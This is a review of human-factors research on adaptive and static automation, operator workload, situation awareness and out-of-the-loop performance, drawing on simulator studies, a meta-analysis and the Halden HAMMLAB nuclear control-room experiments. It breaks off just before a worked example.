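The one significant benefit of adaptive allocation depended on the students' attitudes. In the yoked condition, students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency about automation remembered fewer gauge readings than the others. With the adaptive system, the two groups did about equally well. This result rests on about nine students in each combination of attitude and condition, and recalling gauge readings is a narrow test of whether someone understands a situation.

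The two experiments' results may differ because the automation relieved Prinzel's students of more of their work. Tracking was most of what they did, whereas Bailey's students still had several other tasks when the computer took over tracking.

### Adaptive automation compared with constant automation

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009) compared adaptive with static automation. Students supervised drones and ground robots on a simulated reconnaissance mission. They planned routes, answered messages and pressed a key when a target moved on a map. In one condition they had no software to recognise targets, and in the static condition the software was always on. In the adaptive condition, it started only when a student's detection of these movements fell below a set level.

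O'Hara and Higgins summarise four similar experiments. Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) combined performance on several drone tasks into a single score, then increased automation when the score fell below one threshold and reduced it when the score rose above another. Calhoun and colleagues (2012) used a similar trigger for image analysis and decision tasks. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) had students look for threats and map changes while operating a ground robot. The level of automation depended on the number of targets on the display. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) provided automation only when students had many vehicles to control.

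The table shows how the adaptive condition compared with the static one in each experiment.

| Experiment | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) | Better detection of changes | No significant difference | Lower |
| Calhoun and colleagues (2011) | Better image analysis; other tasks similar, but not all significant | Rated higher | Rated lower |
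| Calhoun and colleagues (2012) | Faster and more accurate | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) | Better threat detection; no difference in detecting changes | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) | No difference in detection | Better | Lower |

Four of the five experiments found some improvement in performance, and none found higher workload. This conflicts with O'Hara and Higgins's general remark that adaptive automation is likely to increase workload compared with static automation. That may be true when operators have to command the changes themselves, but in all five experiments the changes were automatic.

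The results for situation awareness are weaker. O'Hara and Higgins report that many researchers did not say whether they had measured awareness of the overall situation, of the automation's activity, or both. An operator could know the state of the plant but not which tasks the automation was performing, and a single score might not show this.

A static condition also does not control for the total amount of help. An adaptive system that spends more time at a high degree of automation than the static system may produce better results simply because it does more of the work. If it spends less time there and performance still improves, the case for adaptation is stronger. A yoked group would control for the amount of help, because its members get the same help on the same schedule as their partners in the adaptive group, regardless of their own workload or performance.

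### The cost of switching

Cosenzo and colleagues looked separately at periods when the task became harder and when it became easier. When the number of targets rose, students' detection of threats declined less with adaptive automation than with static automation. But it held up just as well with no automation, so the advantage over static automation did not show that the extra help was useful. When the number fell, students detected threats better with adaptive automation than with static automation or none.

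In a follow-up with similar tasks, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that more automation helped at both low and high task loads, but switching harmed performance when the load was high. They suggested that the changes distracted students who were already very busy. If so, adding automation during a peak may initially make the peak worse. A static design with more automation would help without interrupting the operator.

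Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) found a similar disruption in students playing the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. The automation showed where a block would land. Switching from manual to automatic, or back, disrupted the players' mental rotation of the blocks. In the most difficult version, players did better after a switch to automatic than after a switch to manual, and in the easiest version the opposite was true. This fits the idea that people need more help when the work is hard. But the switches followed a fixed schedule, and O'Hara and Higgins note that the switches may have come at bad moments that a good trigger would avoid.

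The length of the disruption matters as well as its size. A few seconds of confusion matter little if several minutes of useful help follow, but they matter a lot if the automation is about to switch back. Short experiments with frequent changes may therefore exaggerate how much switching disrupts operators on average in a system that changes once an hour. They may also understate how disruptive each change is in a plant, where operators have more to reconstruct.

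### Which work the automation takes over

The timing of help may matter less than whether it takes over the right task. Kaber and colleagues (2005) had students clear simulated aircraft to land, and automated one part of the job at a time: acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions or carrying them out. The students were also to monitor a gauge, but only when they had attention to spare. The automation started when they neglected the gauge and returned the work to them when they monitored it well.

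Students did better when the automation acquired information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. This may be because people can accept a collected reading or a completed action without much thought, but have to work out whether they agree with an analysis or a decision. The experiment tested where adaptive automation helps, so it does not show that adaptive automation is better than providing the same help all the time.

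Taylor and colleagues (2013) compared static with adaptive automation in a task where students drove a simulated ground robot while looking for threats and for changes on a map. The automation was either always available (static) or available depending on demands such as the number of threats (adaptive). It helped with the kind of mental demand that the task imposed in only some trials. Adaptive automation improved performance more than static automation when the help matched the demand. When the help did not match, it was much less effective and sometimes increased workload, which Taylor and colleagues attributed to distraction.

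This agrees with Rusnock's simulation, in which automating the search for map changes did little to help an operator overloaded by the search for threats. O'Hara and Higgins suspect that poor matching explains some of the inconsistent results in other studies, but they found only one experiment, Taylor's, that tested the idea directly.

High workload alone would therefore be an inadequate basis for choosing what to automate in a control room. If a crew was struggling to explain contradictory instruments and operating the valves took hardly any of its attention, automating the valves would help little and would give the crew one more thing to monitor.

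### Who commands the change

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) had students supervise several simulated vehicles with low, medium or high automation. Either the students chose when to change the level of automation, or the system changed it according to their performance. Students who chose the changes themselves performed better and were more confident, but had a higher workload. Kidwell and colleagues suggested that making the decision kept the students involved and made the system more predictable.

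Bailey and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in their second experiment, which used the same tasks as their first. Students could press a key to automate the tracking for 10 seconds, and yoked students got the same periods of automation without pressing anything. The students with the key made larger errors in fuel management (an average score of 183, compared with 128 for the yoked group) and rated their workload higher (73, compared with 60.5). Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to ask for help had become an extra task.

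People who used the key more often also tracked less accurately. Using it did not necessarily harm their tracking, since those who were already struggling had more reason to ask for help.

Commanding changes added work in both experiments, but its effect on performance differed, possibly because the comparison groups did. Kidwell's students did better than others whose automation followed a performance trigger, while Bailey's did worse than others who had the same automation without having to ask for it. The 10-second limit also meant that a student who wanted a minute of help had to ask six times. Bailey and colleagues acknowledged that a longer period, or one chosen by the operator, might have worked better.

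They also compared the students who had the key with those in their first experiment who had the brain-signal trigger. Workload was 20 per cent lower with the trigger, and performance did not differ significantly. However, the two groups came from separate experiments, and the automation started by the trigger could last for any length of time.

In a study by Li and colleagues (2013), students moved a simulated robot arm, as an astronaut might do to position cargo, with automation that helped them avoid collisions and follow a path. In the combined condition, both the student and a performance trigger could change the automation, and the student could override the system. In other conditions, only the student could change the automation, only the trigger could, or the allocation was static.

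The combination generally produced better performance and lower workload, and students preferred it to the other three conditions. When asked to choose between the two triggers, they preferred their own commands because they felt more in control and the system's changes had sometimes confused them. A combined design may work well because operators can correct a badly timed change and do not have to notice every moment when they need help. The evidence so far comes mainly from one experiment with a robot arm.

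### Detecting failures after a spell of manual work

Most of these experiments measured how well people worked while the automation was functioning. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether adaptive allocation helps people notice when automation fails. Participants without professional experience spent three 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the automation missed a fault.

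In one adaptive group, every participant monitored the engines by hand for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only participants whose detection of failures had been below a set standard did so. Control groups had automatic monitoring throughout.

All groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes with automation. After the manual period, both adaptive groups detected significantly more than they had before. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66 per cent, and say this was the only experiment they found that specifically tested whether adaptive allocation helps operators manage automation failures.

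The experiment is strong evidence that a period of manual work can restore attention to an automated task, but weaker evidence for triggering that work by the operator's performance. The group that took over at a set time also improved, so a fixed schedule was enough to produce the benefit. Detection was usually poor beforehand, so many participants in the performance-triggered group probably received much the same treatment. A plant could therefore try scheduled periods of manual operation without measuring operators' performance.

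The manual spell may also have served as practice. Participants who had just spent 10 minutes looking for engine faults had a clearer idea of what a missed fault looked like. Operators with years of training might gain less from practice, but they could still benefit from renewed attention. The experiment ran for only about 40 minutes after the manual spell, which is too short to show how often an operator on a long shift would need one.

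Other research suggests that variety helps people understand automation even when the changes are not adaptive. McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman (2005) varied the automation on a schedule during a simulated battle. Participants made more accurate decisions with automated advice if an earlier segment had given them automated information instead of advice. Working with the information themselves may have made them better at judging the advice, which was not always correct.

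### Experiments closer to plant operation

Controlling a continuous process is more like a nuclear operator's work than flying drones is. Ting and colleagues (2010) had graduate students manage a simulated cabin air system. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, temperature, humidity and other quantities within limits, and the students monitored and adjusted them. The five levels of automation differed in how many quantities the system controlled by itself. A combination of the students' brain and heart signals determined which level was used.

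The students performed better with this system than with the alternative, both on the main task and on a second task, and they reported less strain. O'Hara and Higgins call the alternative non-adaptive, but they also describe it as triggered by errors, and their own definition of adaptive automation includes automation that changes in response to an operator's errors. The experiment may therefore show only that bodily signals worked better as a trigger than errors did, and not whether either is better than a fixed allocation.

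Ryser (2003) studied trainee operators running a simulated methanol plant. One group trained mainly with manual control, another with a high degree of automation, and a third with a degree that varied between trials. The third group developed the best understanding of the automation's role. Although the allocation never changed during a trial, the participants and the process make this experiment more relevant to plant operation than most. It suggests that training with several configurations could provide some of the understanding that researchers hope to get from adaptive allocation.

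### How far the results apply to licensed crews

There are few controlled experiments to generalise from. *Teaming With Technology* required studies to report enough statistics to calculate an effect size. Its search found 280 records. About 50 articles were read in full, and about 15 of those were excluded. The 2025 US Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues added a group of professionals, but it compared suggested changes with forced ones and did not include a static allocation.

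O'Hara and Higgins say that most of the research used students with little training on simplified desktop versions of real systems. Students and professionals approach decisions differently. A student who has just learned a task may need help that an experienced operator doesn't, so studies of students could exaggerate the benefits of automation. A sudden change could also disrupt an experienced operator more than a student if the operator has an established way of working.

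*Implementing adaptive function allocation* reports an aviation simulation in which pilots tracked a target, monitored systems and identified other targets. Adaptive allocation counteracted an expected decline in tracking, and the results supported basing changes in allocation on both the pilot's performance and the needs of the mission. Because the participants were pilots, it is less likely that the benefits occur only in novices. But tracking errors show up within seconds, while an operator's misunderstanding of a slow plant process may have no visible effect for many minutes.

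The tasks in these experiments also had obvious goals and frequent opportunities to respond, unlike supervising a plant at steady power. Unusual plant events pose a different difficulty, because the crew has to work out what is happening before anyone can say which task needs help.

Most participants also worked alone, while a nuclear crew has to coordinate. O'Hara and Higgins cite a warning that one team member may change the automation without the others knowing. For example, a turbine operator might hand control of a system to the automation while the supervisor is directing the crew through a procedure. The turbine operator may then have less to do, but the supervisor has to know about the change, and another operator may be relying on the old division of work. An experiment with one student can measure how the automation reduces that person's workload, but not how the change affects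 the rest of a crew.

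## How high automation takes operators out of the loop

An operator who is out of the loop has lost track of an automated process and is slow or unable to take it over. Advocates of adaptive allocation hope it will prevent this, but most researchers have studied the problem by fixing automation at different levels, making it fail, and comparing the results.

### How an operator loses track

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a boiler at a set level by adjusting a feed valve. Operators who did this by hand had to watch both the level and the valve. With the controller doing it, they check those instruments less often because they rarely need to act. Then a feed pump starts to wear out. The controller opens the valve further to compensate, so the level stays normal. An operator who last checked the valve an hour ago still believes it is half open. Once the valve is fully open, the controller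 can no longer compensate, so the level falls and an alarm sounds. After an hour with almost nothing to do, the operator has to find the cause, control the level by hand, and work through the alarm procedure at the same time.

Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems also monitor the quantities they control for unusual movements. Asking operators to be more vigilant is unlikely to work, because in laboratory studies Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Requiring them to keep a log is not much better, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

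Taking over is slow partly because operators need time to build up a picture of the process. Bainbridge pointed out that this picture consists of predictions and decisions, which operators cannot simply read off the instruments. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act a minute after an alarm has no time for that preparation. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response is adequate for failures that develop within seconds. For slower failures, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

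O'Hara and Higgins use the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 as an example from aviation. The airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude in turbulence. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. The official investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed information.

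### Monitoring, trust, awareness and skill

Researchers use "out of the loop" to describe reduced monitoring, over-trust, loss of situation awareness and loss of manual skill. These often occur together, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Reduced monitoring means that the operator checks the automated process less often or less attentively. This can be a reasonable choice, because watching a controller that has worked for years takes time from other tasks. It can also be involuntary, since an operator's mind may wander even while they are facing the right screen. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes the out-of-the-loop problem as a deterioration of attention.

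Over-trust is a mistaken belief that the automation can handle the situation. An operator may check every relevant reading and still believe the automation when the readings contradict it. Bainbridge saw a problem that diligence cannot solve: designers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then ask a person to judge whether those decisions are right.

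An operator who watches the instruments and doesn't overtrust the automation can also fail to understand the situation, because decisions are automated. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants navigate with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and then made it fail. Participants made decisions more slowly after the failure, and this slowing was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working out what to do to passively taking in the system's output.

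Operators who only monitor an automated process gradually lose manual skill. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators can move a process to a new value smoothly with very few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may control the process like a beginner. If the process then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a plant fault or their own clumsy control. The knowledge needed to diagnose faults also becomes harder to recall without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. There is a similar concern in aviation. O'Hara and Higgins cite a 2013 safety alert in which the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly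 by hand.

An experiment lasting a few hours can test monitoring, trust and awareness, but it shows little about skills that fade over months or years.

### Two experiments on managing faults

Two groups of researchers studied these problems with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Automatic controllers keep the cabin air within limits, and the participant identifies and manages faults. In *The effects of level of automation on the out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2001) examined how much of this work to automate. In a 2002 journal article, Lorenz and colleagues compared three levels of support. At the low level, a computerised guide helped participants find the fault. At the medium level, the system diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery plan. At the high level, it also carried out the plan, subject to the participant's approval or veto. The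 support failed completely in 10 per cent of trials.

While the automation worked, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced workload. When it failed, participants' fault identification slowed more at the medium level than at the high level, which Lorenz and colleagues had not expected. Records of which information participants looked up suggested that those at the high level, who did not have to carry out the recovery themselves, used the time to study the fault.

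Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, questioned how clear this result was. The high-level system gave participants a fixed time to veto its plan, so time pressure differed between the levels, and participants also improved a great deal with practice. Their experiment used essentially the same task with 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. The first group worked by hand throughout. The second had an aid that gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also recommended actions, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them.

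After a day of training, each student worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three. Near the end of the fourth block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for an extra, seventh fault. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

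| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the correct repair order, with a working aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen outside its limits, with a working aid | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 43% | 50% | 36% |
| Manual control of oxygen in the last block, compared with the first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

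The most automated aid gave the best routine results, and its users reported the largest fall in workload. They were also the only group whose manual control of the oxygen got worse. Diagnostic accuracy did not fall in any of the three aided groups, and students found faults faster in the last block than in the first. The difference in manual control may therefore have little to do with awareness. Unlike the other two groups, the students with the most automation had not kept practising manual control while they used their aid.

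The aid's wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 students who had an aid, while 13 of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly. The degree of automation made no significant difference. Of the 18 misled students, 7 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 accepted the diagnosis even though they had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had with earlier faults, while those who missed it did not. A system that tracked which instruments an operator consulted would have judged that most of the misled students were monitoring carefully.

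Automated aids can mislead professionals too. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right, but did worse than with no aid at all when it was wrong. The aid that recommended actions did more harm when wrong.

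### The routine-failure trade-off

Many researchers expect such results to follow a general pattern, in which more automation helps while it works but hurts more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main evidence is their group's 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 18 earlier experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

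The researchers first ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at rank 0. All 18 experiments compared designs that could be ranked this way.

They then ranked the results. Two conditions got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise they tied. Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If *C* pairs of conditions come in the same order in both rankings, *D* pairs come in opposite orders, *N* is the total number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of ties in each ranking, then

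τ = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂))

In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the three aids form three pairs. For manual control after the aid was gone, the two less automated groups tied, and both did better than the most automated group. That gives *C* = 0, *D* = 2, *N* = 3, *T*₁ = 0 and *T*₂ = 1, so τ = −2/√6, or −0.82, which matches the value in the meta-analysis. A slight decline produced a score close to the minimum because tau does not measure the size of a difference.

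Finally, the researchers averaged the values of tau for each kind of result.

| Result | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The improvement in routine performance is the best supported of these findings. Performance after a breakdown declined with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, and the average decline was statistically significant. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four, and the average fall was not statistically significant.

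Situation awareness declined in five experiments, improved in two and did not change in four, so the average is only weak evidence of a loss. The researchers also counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. But such errors can come from over-trust, as with the students who checked everything and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

The researchers proposed that losses grow sharply when automation goes beyond analysing information and starts to select actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggested that this happens because choosing actions helps operators stay aware of the situation, and automation that chooses for them removes this benefit.

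The −0.90 is less decisive than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, with 56 students, manual control suffered only when the aid carried out actions, not when it recommended them. That is one stage later than the proposed boundary. The pilots' response to wrong advice about icing fits the boundary better, but it doesn't show how well they would work without advice.

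A more recent study of simulated air traffic control supports the general pattern. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants had to prevent conflicts between aircraft. When the automation missed a conflict, participants with less automation resolved it faster than those with more.

Students took part in 14 of the 18 pooled experiments. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning have used results from Halden to challenge the claim that the trade-off applies in such settings.

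### When rare failures outweigh routine gains

Even if the trade-off holds in a plant, a designer needs to know how large the gains and losses are and how often failures happen. Suppose that a designer can express the result of each episode of work as a loss, such as minutes of lost production, and has these invented averages:

| Automation | Loss in a routine episode | Loss in an episode with a failure |
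|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 30 |
| High | 4 | 100 |

If a proportion *p* of episodes involves a failure, the average loss per episode is:

- with low automation: 10(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 10 + 20*p*
- with high automation: 4(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 4 + 96*p*

Low and high automation have the same average loss when 76*p* = 6, or *p* is about 7.9 per cent. If failures are rarer than that, high automation has the lower average loss. If one episode in a hundred has a failure, the average loss is 10.2 for low automation and about 5 for high.

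More generally, the break-even point is *g*/(*g* + *c*), where *g* is how much high automation reduces the loss in a routine episode and *c* is how much it increases the loss in a failure. In the example, *g* is 6 and *c* is 70. If the failure loss with high automation is 200 instead of 100, the break-even point drops to 3.4 per cent, and if it is 1,000, to 0.6 per cent. With a failure loss of 1,000 and a failure in one episode out of a hundred, the average loss would be about 14 with high automation, against 10.2 with low.

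The meta-analysis cannot supply these numbers. Tau would be the same whether the failure loss with high automation was 100 or 1,000, as long as the order of the conditions did not change. The original experiments also measured different outcomes, such as seconds of delay or the share of correct decisions, that have no common unit of loss.

The experiments also do not show how often automation would fail in a plant, because the experimenters decide when it fails. Lorenz and colleagues' 10 per cent failure rate would favour low automation in the example above, but a plant's automation should fail far less often. The loss from each failure may also depend on how rare failures are. Operators who have never seen a controller fail may cope worse than operators who deal with a failure every month, so more reliable automation could increase the loss from each remaining failure.

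### Keeping operators involved

This account suggests two remedies. A designer can choose a fixed, intermediate degree of automation that always leaves operators some of the work, or automate more and periodically return the work to them.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes experiments with intermediate degrees of automation, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved. This approach assumes that losses when automation fails stay small up to some degree of automation, and that designers can find that degree. A meta-analysis did not identify one. Its researchers thought each increase in automation probably added some risk, and they rejected the rule that a medium degree is best. However, they advised leaving operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a failed takeover would be serious.

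Choosing an intermediate design also means assuming that the work left to operators helps them understand the process. Participants at Lorenz and colleagues' medium level had to carry out the recovery plan themselves, yet their fault identification suffered more when the support failed. A control-room crew opening valves on a computer's instructions could likewise stay busy without learning much about the plant. Bainbridge similarly argued that advice from computers gives operators no practice in thinking for themselves.

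Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impractical. Some operators may welcome this, as Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were present. In the 1996 flight-simulation experiment, 10 minutes of manual monitoring improved the detection of later failures, which suggests that a manual period can also restore attention.

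Periodically returning work to operators makes sense only if the plant can tolerate less precise control for a while, the handovers are safe, and the benefit lasts until the next failure. Manual skill could plausibly last that long, but an operator who controls the boiler by hand in the morning will not know from that how far open its feed valve is in the afternoon. A schedule frequent enough to maintain skill may therefore be far too infrequent to keep operators aware of the plant's current state.

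## The Halden laboratory and its search for out-of-the-loop events

Researchers at Halden, a town in southern Norway, looked for out-of-the-loop problems in professional crews instead of students. They expected high automation to cause such problems and damage performance, but concluded that the damage did not occur. The strength of that conclusion depends on how the laboratory measures performance and how the researchers searched for cases.

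### From a test reactor to a simulated control room

The Halden Reactor Project began in 1958 as an international research programme centred on a test reactor. The Norwegian Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) hosts the work under the auspices of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body. According to IFE's *OECD NEA Halden HTO Project*, more than 100 organisations have taken part, with up to 20 member countries at one time. Some staff tested fuels and materials in the reactor, while others studied the people and computers that control a plant.

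The control-room research began in 1967, when the members decided to find out whether computers could supervise and control a reactor. Halden's engineers built an experimental control room, equipped with colour screens, next to the conventional one (Halden Reactor Project, 2013). From 1973 to 1975, regular shift crews ran the reactor continuously from the new room, with the old one on standby. Poorly designed control-room displays played an important part in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After the accident, safety authorities became much more interested in operators, and Halden needed a laboratory to study them.

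The Halden laboratory, HAMMLAB, opened in 1983 with a full-scope simulator, which models a whole plant and responds in real time to everything operators can do from the control room. In its first years, researchers mostly tested aids for detecting and diagnosing faults by having operators from the Halden reactor handle the same kinds of disturbance with and without each aid. In 1991, the laboratory moved to larger premises, and the researchers turned to more basic questions, such as how and why operators make errors.

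Two of its simulators matter most for the automation studies. NORS represented the Loviisa plant in Finland. HAMBO, which arrived in 2000, represents Forsmark 3, a Swedish boiling water reactor.

The Halden reactor closed in 2018, but the simulators did not depend on it. A successor programme on people, technology and organisation started in 2021, with twenty organisations from twelve countries and a budget of 150 million Norwegian kroner for its first three years. Its research topics include how adaptive automation affects operators in future plants.

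### How an experiment runs

Experts in plant operation first write the scenarios, each with a starting state, such as steady full power, and a list of malfunctions that the researchers will introduce. A professional crew then runs the simulated plant from computer workstations facing a large overview display. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the room had two operator stations and one supervisor station around 2002.

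The researchers control the simulator and observe the crew from a gallery. IFE's *HAMMLAB*, a description of the present facility, lists what they can record: sound from each person's microphone, video from several cameras, the plant's main variables, and a time-stamped log of every operator action, alarm and inserted malfunction. Sensors can also record eye movements and the electrical activity of the brain and heart. Afterward, the operators fill in questionnaires and discuss the scenario with the researchers.

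In one Halden experiment, reported in *Crew Situation Awareness, Diagnoses, and Performance*, eight crews each worked through five scenarios over two or three days. Crews could solve some scenarios by following rules, but in others they had to reason from their knowledge of the plant.

Skjerve and Bye (2011), in *Simulator-based Human Factors Studies Across 25 Years*, describe the laboratory's conditions as "partially controlled". Every crew can get the same leak at the same moment, but one crew may isolate it in two minutes and another in ten. The plant is then in a different state for each crew, so a later malfunction may be harder for one than for the other. Realism also does not guarantee usable data. *Error detection and recovery*, a report on a 1997 experiment, attributed the lack of clear results from both its statistical and its qualitative analysis to poor data quality.

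The screens may also affect the results. Many operating plants still have wall panels, where each instrument has a fixed place. The Halden Reactor Project notes that operators at computer screens often lose their overview of the plant because they see only a small part of it at a time, and that they cannot easily see what their colleagues are doing. A crew in HAMMLAB could therefore lose track of the plant for reasons unrelated to automation.

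### Scoring performance and awareness

Halden's main measure of task performance is the Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS). Before the experiment, process experts work out what a good crew should detect and do in each scenario, and give the most important items more weight. During the run, an expert in the gallery records which items the crew completes. The score shows how close the crew came to the experts' solution.

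OPAS scores crews as a percentage, which makes performance comparable across scenarios as different as a pump failure and a start-up. It also captures work that barely shows up in the plant data, such as noticing an abnormal trend and telling the supervisor. But it depends on the experts foreseeing the good solutions. If a crew solves the problem in an unexpected way, someone has to decide how much credit to give.

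Halden researchers developed the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) in the 1990s to measure situation awareness. It uses the freeze method, with questions about whether particular pressures, levels and temperatures have changed recently, whether they differ from normal, and how they will develop. The scoring takes account of both correct and false reports of change, because otherwise an operator who claimed that everything was changing would get a high score without knowing the plant's state.

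A later questionnaire, the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ), does not require freezing the simulation. After the scenario, operators judge which plant parameters were important. Wickens and colleagues object that this partly measures general knowledge of the plant. An operator who knows that the state of a valve matters, but not whether the valve is open, could be out of the loop and still get a good IPAQ score.

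### The automation studies from 1997 to 2010

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at IFE, later reanalysed several of Halden's automation experiments. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, sets out the sequence of studies.

| Year | Study | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Trust in Automation | Operators' trust in automatic systems |
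| 1998 | Types of Automation | Scenarios with more or less automation |
| 2000 and 2001 | Human-Centred Automation | How much of the automation's activity the display showed |
| 2001–02 | Procedure Automation (two experiments) | How much of a procedure the computer carried out |
| 2004 | Extended Teamwork | Cooperation in advanced future plants |
| 2009 | Coping with Automation, including a search for out-of-the-loop events | Automation that ran most of a plant start-up |

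The programme began with the 1997 study, which examined trust in automation. Operators can trust automation more or less than its reliability warrants. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, a Halden conference paper, raises the possibility that operators with misplaced trust also misjudge their own performance. They would then have no reason to check more carefully or ask for help.

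The Extended Teamwork study of 2004 explored how operators might work together under new ways of running advanced reactors. Halden researchers who reviewed four of the laboratory's studies concluded that, in unforeseen events, crews could not rely on procedures alone and depended heavily on the information on the displays. Spoken feedback from the automation helped crews work with it, but the researchers thought automation could not replace a colleague in the same room when a crew had to recover from an unforeseen event.

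Halden also tried to compare allocations without a crew, using a function allocation method called FAME that replaced the operator with a computer model. Bye, Hollnagel and colleagues (1999), in *Analysing automation degree and information exchange in joint cognitive systems*, describe a simulated operator, a simulated automatic system and a communication manager, all connected to a plant simulator. The operator model contained a hierarchy of tasks and goals, and it linked the operator's control of the plant to their understanding of the situation. Researchers could run scenarios with different allocations and vary how much information the operator and the automation each received.

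Bye (1999), in *Human-machine function allocation*, described the aim as an allocation that would maximise operators' understanding and ability to handle unexpected events. A model makes it easy to try many fixed allocations before building any of them. But its predictions depend on how the simulated operator responds to surprise, the part of human behaviour designers know least about. In 2002, Halden planned to test FAME with scenarios from the human-centred automation experiments, which would allow a comparison with real crews.

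The work changed direction after 2010. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes how researchers first designed prototypes, then reanalyzed the older experiments, and then ran small studies of single operators handling automation failures in a simulated small reactor.

### Sorting scenarios by level of automation

Most researchers who study the degree of automation keep the task the same and change how much of it is automated. In 1998, Halden's researchers deliberately let the task vary with the automation. They believed that the two are so closely connected in a real plant that separating them would produce artificial results. For example, a turbine start-up involves sequence programs because it is a start-up, and an operator would never do it with the automation used for a different task.

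They therefore built the level of automation into the scenarios. They planned to compare high with low automation and high with low complexity, using realistic events in the NORS simulator. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios, classified them, and adjusted them to fit the design.

This made the results hard to interpret. If crews perform worse in a scenario with high automation than in one with low automation, the automation may be responsible, or the events in the first scenario may have been harder to diagnose. Matching the scenarios for complexity helps only if the experts can judge complexity accurately. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data and got ambiguous results.

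They then checked whether the experts had classified the scenarios correctly. The simulator had five kinds of automatic device: controllers, interlocks, limitations, protections and sequence programs. For the six scenarios, the available information covered how many devices of each kind were involved, how long they were active, and "manual replacements", which apparently means work that operators did in place of a device.

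One index counted the activities of controllers, protections and programs and subtracted the number of manual replacements:

level of automation = Σ*aᵢ* − Σ*bᵢ*

Each *aᵢ* is a count of automatic activity and each *bᵢ* a count of manual replacements. Another index subtracted the duration of manual work from the duration of automatic activity. Others combined counts with durations, ignored manual work, or treated each kind of device separately.

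An example with invented figures shows how much the choice can matter:

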